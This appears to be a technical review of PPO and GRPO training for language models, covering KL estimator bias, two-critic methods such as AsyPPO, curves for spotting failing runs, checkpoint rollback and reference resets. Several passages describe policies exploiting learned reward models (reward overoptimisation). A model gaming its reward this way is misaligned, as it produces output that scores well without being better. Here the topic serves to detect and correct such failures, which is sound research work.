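Part of the bias may arise because the algorithm computes the KL estimate while it is updating the policy, so after the first update the samples come from a slightly older policy. This is unlikely to explain all of the bias. Even if the older policy were identical to the reference and the probability of every sampled token fell by 20%, the average log ratio would be −0.22, still above −0.241.

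A mismatch between the sampling settings used for generation and those used for scoring could have a larger effect. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the true KL is 0.10. But if the generation software always picks the more likely token while the training code scores it with the full distribution, the estimate is −0.29. Sampling at a low temperature or leaving out unlikely tokens can cause a smaller error of the same kind when the policy is broader than the reference. A policy with an entropy bonus and an entropy above 2.0 could plausibly be that broad.

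Using $k_1$ in the loss can lower the KL estimate on the training batch, but it cannot make the average estimate negative on fresh, correctly sampled text. Finding the cause would require checking the sampling settings in the code and comparing the estimate with the exact KL over the vocabulary at the same positions.

SAFE's penalty applies only when the smoothed estimate exceeds 0.1, so if the estimates were too low, the penalty may have been inactive for much of the run. The main differences from PPO would then be the entropy bonus and the changes to the critic and reward scaling.

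### Using disagreement between critics

SAFE's two critics may also be too similar for the soft minimum to matter. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) started two critics from the same pretrained model with different output layers and trained them on the same data. The critics behaved almost identically, and averaging their predictions helped little. SAFE's critics share even more, since they use the same network up to the output layers. If their predictions differ by 0.02, the soft minimum at $\alpha=0.1$ is only 0.0005 below the average.

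To make the critics differ, Liu and colleagues divided the responses to each prompt between them. Each critic saw every prompt but only half of its responses. Their algorithm, AsyPPO, averages the two predictions to calculate the advantages. It then uses the disagreement to decide which tokens to train on:

- It sets the advantage to zero for the 20% of positions where the critics agree most, on the assumption that the policy has little left to learn there.
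- It leaves the 20% where they disagree most out of the entropy bonus, on the assumption that the choice of token there has little to do with the outcome.

The critics can be much smaller than the policy, which makes using two practical. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could reliably train a 14-billion-parameter policy, while a single critic of that size could not. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, AsyPPO was about 3 percentage points more accurate than GRPO on average across four mathematics benchmarks. AsyPPO also used about 20% less peak memory than PPO with a full-sized critic.

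Ignoring the positions where the critics agreed most closely raised a smaller model's accuracy by about 6 points when training made four passes over each batch. But critics can also agree at important positions. Li and colleagues found that a critic's predictions can stay flat when the policy makes a decisive mistake. Two critics with this weakness would agree there, and AsyPPO might ignore the token that caused the failure.

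The entropy filter raised accuracy by about 7 points and prevented the collapse that an ordinary entropy bonus caused. Its best setting may depend on the model. Filtering 40% of positions kept entropy stable in a 4-billion-parameter policy, but filtering more than 20% led to entropy collapse in an 8-billion-parameter policy.

Liu and colleagues also compared the average of the two critics with their minimum, training the 8-billion-parameter policy with 1.7-billion-parameter critics. The average gave higher accuracy on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, which they take as a sign that overestimation is not a dominant problem in reinforcement learning for language models. The minimum could also have done worse because the algorithm subtracts the critic's prediction from the return, so using the lower prediction raises the advantage most where the critics disagree, even if neither overestimates.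 SAFE's soft minimum has the same drawback.

*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (AsyPPO), which ICLR accepted in 2026, has no KL penalty in its printed loss, and all its experiments used Qwen3 models and mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. It is therefore not a replacement for SAFE in RLHF, where drift can make the reward itself unreliable. But it suggests a useful check for any method with two critics. Logging how far their predictions differ would show whether the second critic adds any information.

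## Recognising a failing run and restoring it

A PPO run can fail even when its reward and loss curves look good. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language policy using a learned reward model and a critic initialised from that reward model. The training loss converged smoothly and the reward kept rising, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the responses any better.

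The KL divergence from the reference model, the average response length and the perplexity all changed markedly when the reward diverged from human judgements. The collapsed policy wrote longer responses with lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the policy gives its own tokens, so its logarithm is an estimate of entropy. The drop in perplexity is therefore direct evidence that entropy falls in PPO with a critic and a learned reward, of which there is little.

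The rewards also developed a long tail. The average can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 because every response gained 0.1, or because one response in ten gained a full point by exploiting some pattern. Plotting the reward's quantiles would distinguish the two cases.

None of these signals occurs only in failing runs. Zheng and colleagues found that length and perplexity changed in much the same way early in all the variants they tried, including the stable ones, and suggest that this may reflect a bias in the reward model. Some variants that normalised and clipped the rewards looked stable for a while but were heading towards failure. Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability, and the bonus was very sensitive to its settings.

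### What each curve shows and hides

| Curve | What it can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Gains on the reward used in training | Reward model errors, and gains limited to the training prompts |
| Held-out performance | Gains on new prompts under a separate judge | Small changes, and lost variety if there is one answer per prompt |
| Reverse KL | Text that is unlikely under the reference | Reference responses that the policy no longer writes |
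| Forward KL | Loss of responses the reference would give | New text that the reference would rarely write |
| Entropy | How widely the policy spreads its probability | Whether the lost variety was useful |
| Response length | Repetition, padding and truncation | Whether extra text helps |
| Value loss | The size of the critic's errors | Their direction |
| Explained variance | Whether predictions follow differences in returns | A constant error |

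A run with a verifiable reward still needs held-out tests. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. That reward combined correctness with points for search behaviour. The ARMOR experiments showed a similar gap on maths problems.

Developers rarely log forward KL, but estimating it takes little compute. They can sample a few hundred responses from the reference model once, store their log-probabilities, and compute the policy's log-probabilities for the same responses at every checkpoint. This requires no new generation, which is usually the slowest part of training. A fixed sample still won't show whether the policy has stopped producing responses that were too rare to appear in it.

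Response length can rise when a run is failing or when it is improving, even within one project. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) describes how a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained at NVIDIA in eight consecutive runs. In the third, responses suddenly became longer because the policy repeated its answers and failed to stop. In the sixth and seventh, length rose along with validation scores. The share of responses that reach the length limit is more informative than the average length.

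The critic's usual curves are also easy to misread. Explained variance compares the variance of the critic's errors with the variance of the returns:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}.$$

It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic that always predicts the same value. Three invented cases, with rewards of 0 or 1, show what it misses:

| Returns and predictions | Value loss | Explained variance | Average of $V-G$ |
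|---|---|---|---|
| Half succeed; critic predicts 0.8 for successes and 0.2 for failures | 0.020 | 0.84 | 0 |
| The same, with every prediction 0.3 higher | 0.065 | 0.84 | +0.3 |
| 99% succeed; critic always predicts 0.99 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

The critic with the lowest value loss does not distinguish high returns from low ones. Its loss is low because the returns hardly vary. Only the last column shows the overestimate, and PPO already has the data to compute it. With complete returns from fresh responses, the batch average of $V-G$ is an unbiased estimate of the critic's average error. If returns have a standard deviation of 1, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.125 for a batch of 64 responses and about 0.03 when averaged over 20 batches. Separate averages for early, middle and late positions would also detect errors that cancel across a response.

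### Why entropy is a poor alarm by itself

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six critic-free methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, training each once with LoRA on 8,000 mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. One method, a GRPO variant called GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of the run. It still raised the MATH500 score from 48.6% to 61.0% with the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% with the larger one. GRPO reached 63.8% and 71.8%. An alarm that stopped every run with near-zero entropy would have lost most of GTPO's gains.

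The low entropy did have a drawback that single-answer accuracy does not measure. At both model sizes, GTPO had the lowest reported chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (85.6% and 89.6%, compared with 92.8% and 94.8% for the untrained models). It also kept the fewest distinct ways of solving a problem. Yu and colleagues counted these by grouping valid solutions by strategy and taking the exponential of the entropy across strategies. Four equally common strategies count as 4, but if one accounts for 97% of solutions and the others for 1% each, the count is about 1.2. GTPO kept 83.7% and 85.9% of the original count.

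Some of the fall in average entropy is harmless, because it comes from failed responses becoming rarer. Failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones for all 12 trained models, and the difference was statistically clear for 10 of them when the two were compared on the same questions. Logging entropy separately for failed and successful responses shows whether it has fallen within either group. In RLHF, the nearest equivalent would be to split responses by a held-out judge's score.

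The covariance formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. This supports the formula as an explanation of why entropy fell, but does not show whether the fall did harm.

The clearest failure in the study was the 7-billion-parameter run with Clip-Cov, the method that limits updates on high-covariance tokens. Its MATH500 accuracy dropped from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. The paper's results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600 and does not explain the difference. Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a boxed final answer, which the reward required, fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

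This made recovery very unlikely. If 1% of responses contain a boxed answer, at least 92% of groups of eight contain none and earn identical rewards. Most updates had no reward differences to learn from, and Clip-Cov's mask was also inactive. Response length and missing answers describe the failure much better than entropy does, although the paper does not establish what started it.

### Five versions of a search agent

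Verma gives a practitioner's account of managing entropy, using a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions with several rounds of search. Training used GRPO with a verifiable reward:

| Version | Change | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| v2 and v3 | Entropy bonus | Collapsed or exploded, depending on the coefficient |
| v4 | Higher upper clipping limit | Fell more slowly but still collapsed |
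| v5 | Clip-Cov with the higher limit and no bonus | Settled near 0.73, then declined to about 0.64 by step 750 |

In v1, the responses to each prompt became so similar that their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled without the run crashing. Verma first described v5 as reaching an equilibrium at 0.73 and later corrected this to a slow decline. The published curve interpolates between a few logged points, so its damped oscillation is partly a guess. The stable band is several times higher than v1's starting entropy, which is a reason not to copy an entropy target from one configuration to another.

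Verma reports that accuracy rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points on two question-answering benchmarks between steps 500 and 750 of v5. Those evaluations used only about 36 questions each, so the gains amount to about three questions and two questions, respectively. At 50% accuracy, the standard error with 36 questions is about 8 points. Verma later switched to 500 questions, which reduces it to about 2 points.

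In a separate series of failed runs, the agent's behaviour gave an earlier warning, as the number of search turns per question spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. As a rule of thumb for these runs, Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when the count exceeds 1.5 times its baseline. A successful agent could also exceed this threshold. In *Long-MDR*, a 2026 project on training research agents, average tool calls rose from 14.3 to 21.7, a factor of 1.52, while validation scores improved and the limit on turns tripled.

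### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to answer questions by searching the web and examining images. They used RLOO, without a critic, and a language model scored each final answer against a known one. Their collapse rule requires a fall in entropy together with a plateau in the score. With $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ as the moving averages of entropy and score at update $u$, the conditions are

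$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\ge\delta_H\quad\text{and}\quad|\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a$$

for several consecutive checks. The score leaves out the bonuses and penalties for behaviour that are part of the training reward.

When the rule detects a collapse, training returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse, restoring the policy and the optimiser. Training then resumes with an entropy coefficient of 0.005 and a learning rate lowered from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $1.5\times10^{-6}$. Tai and colleagues prefer this to using a strong entropy bonus throughout, which could disrupt early learning, when the policy still explores enough.

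The rescue was applied once, from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered in the resumed run, which also had slower KL growth and higher validation scores than the original continuation. At step 25, the resumed policy scored 42.3% on a multimodal browsing benchmark with up to 75 tool turns, and 35.7% in the main evaluation, which allowed 50. At the average generation time of 25.3 minutes per step, repeating five steps takes about two hours.

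The comparison does not show which change helped. Rolling back and continuing with the old settings might also have worked, since new random samples could have produced a different result. The paper also omits the window and the thresholds.

The rule misses a collapse if the score falls sharply. Suppose $\delta_H$ is 0.1 and $\delta_a$ is 0.01. If entropy falls by 0.15 while the score goes from 0.420 to 0.425, the rule is met. If the score falls from 0.42 to 0.30 instead, the change is too large to be a plateau, so the rule is not met. Removing the absolute value, so that any gain below $\delta_a$ qualifies, would fix this. It would not help with overoptimisation of a learned reward, where the score keeps rising, or with failures in which entropy rises. For those, the score in the rule has to come from a separate judge.

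In PPO, a rollback should also restore the critic, its optimiser, any running reward statistics and the KL coefficient. Otherwise, the restored policy would be trained using value estimates learned from the collapsed one. If the collapsed policy earned 0.4 on average and the restored policy earns 0.7, those estimates would start about 0.3 too low. If no matching critic checkpoint exists, developers can freeze the policy and train the critic alone for a while, which Zheng and colleagues recommend doing at the start of training. The stronger entropy bonus is riskier in RLHF because it often led to overoptimisation in Çağatan and Akgün's runs.

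### Resetting the reference

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* project kept the policy's weights and replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. This "hard reset" also cleared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. The project trained with GRPO, using verifiable rewards for maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. Without a reset, the KL term could come to dominate the loss as the policy moved away from its starting point, shrinking the useful updates even with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001.

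The team reset the reference policy and the optimiser when validation scores fell or levelled off, sometimes with a spike in KL. When they extended the first run unchanged, its score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. After a reset with otherwise identical settings, validation scores continued to improve. This is the best evidence for the method, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new reference policy and how much from clearing the optimiser.

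Later resets came with other changes, including new training data, a penalty for responses that failed to stop, more responses per prompt and a longer context. *Scaling Up RL* reports improvements from the whole recipe of 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, which the original model often did not follow.

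Each reset also removes the pull towards the original model. The effect is exact if every round of training reaches the optimum of its KL-penalised objective. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, the second multiplies the result by the same factor, and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the policy that a single round would give with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. For two responses that the original reference treats as equally likely, with rewards 0.1 apart and $\beta=0.05$, the rounds go as follows:

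| Round | Odds | Reverse KL from latest reference | Reverse KL from original | Forward KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 : 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 55 : 1 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 403 : 1 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 2,981 : 1 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 3.31 |

The KL in the training log would shrink with every round, while the policy's probability of giving one of the two responses fell almost to zero. Anyone who resets the reference should therefore keep the original model and continue to measure the KL divergence between it and the policy in both directions.

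NVIDIA risked little by replacing the original reference policy, because its rewards were verifiable and its penalty coefficient was so small. In RLHF, the original reference keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. Resetting the reference after overoptimisation has begun would make it a policy that already exploits the reward model, and the penalty would then hinder a return to better responses. It is safer to go back to a checkpoint that a separate judge still rates well, collect new preference labels on that checkpoint's responses, retrain the reward model, and only then reset the reference.
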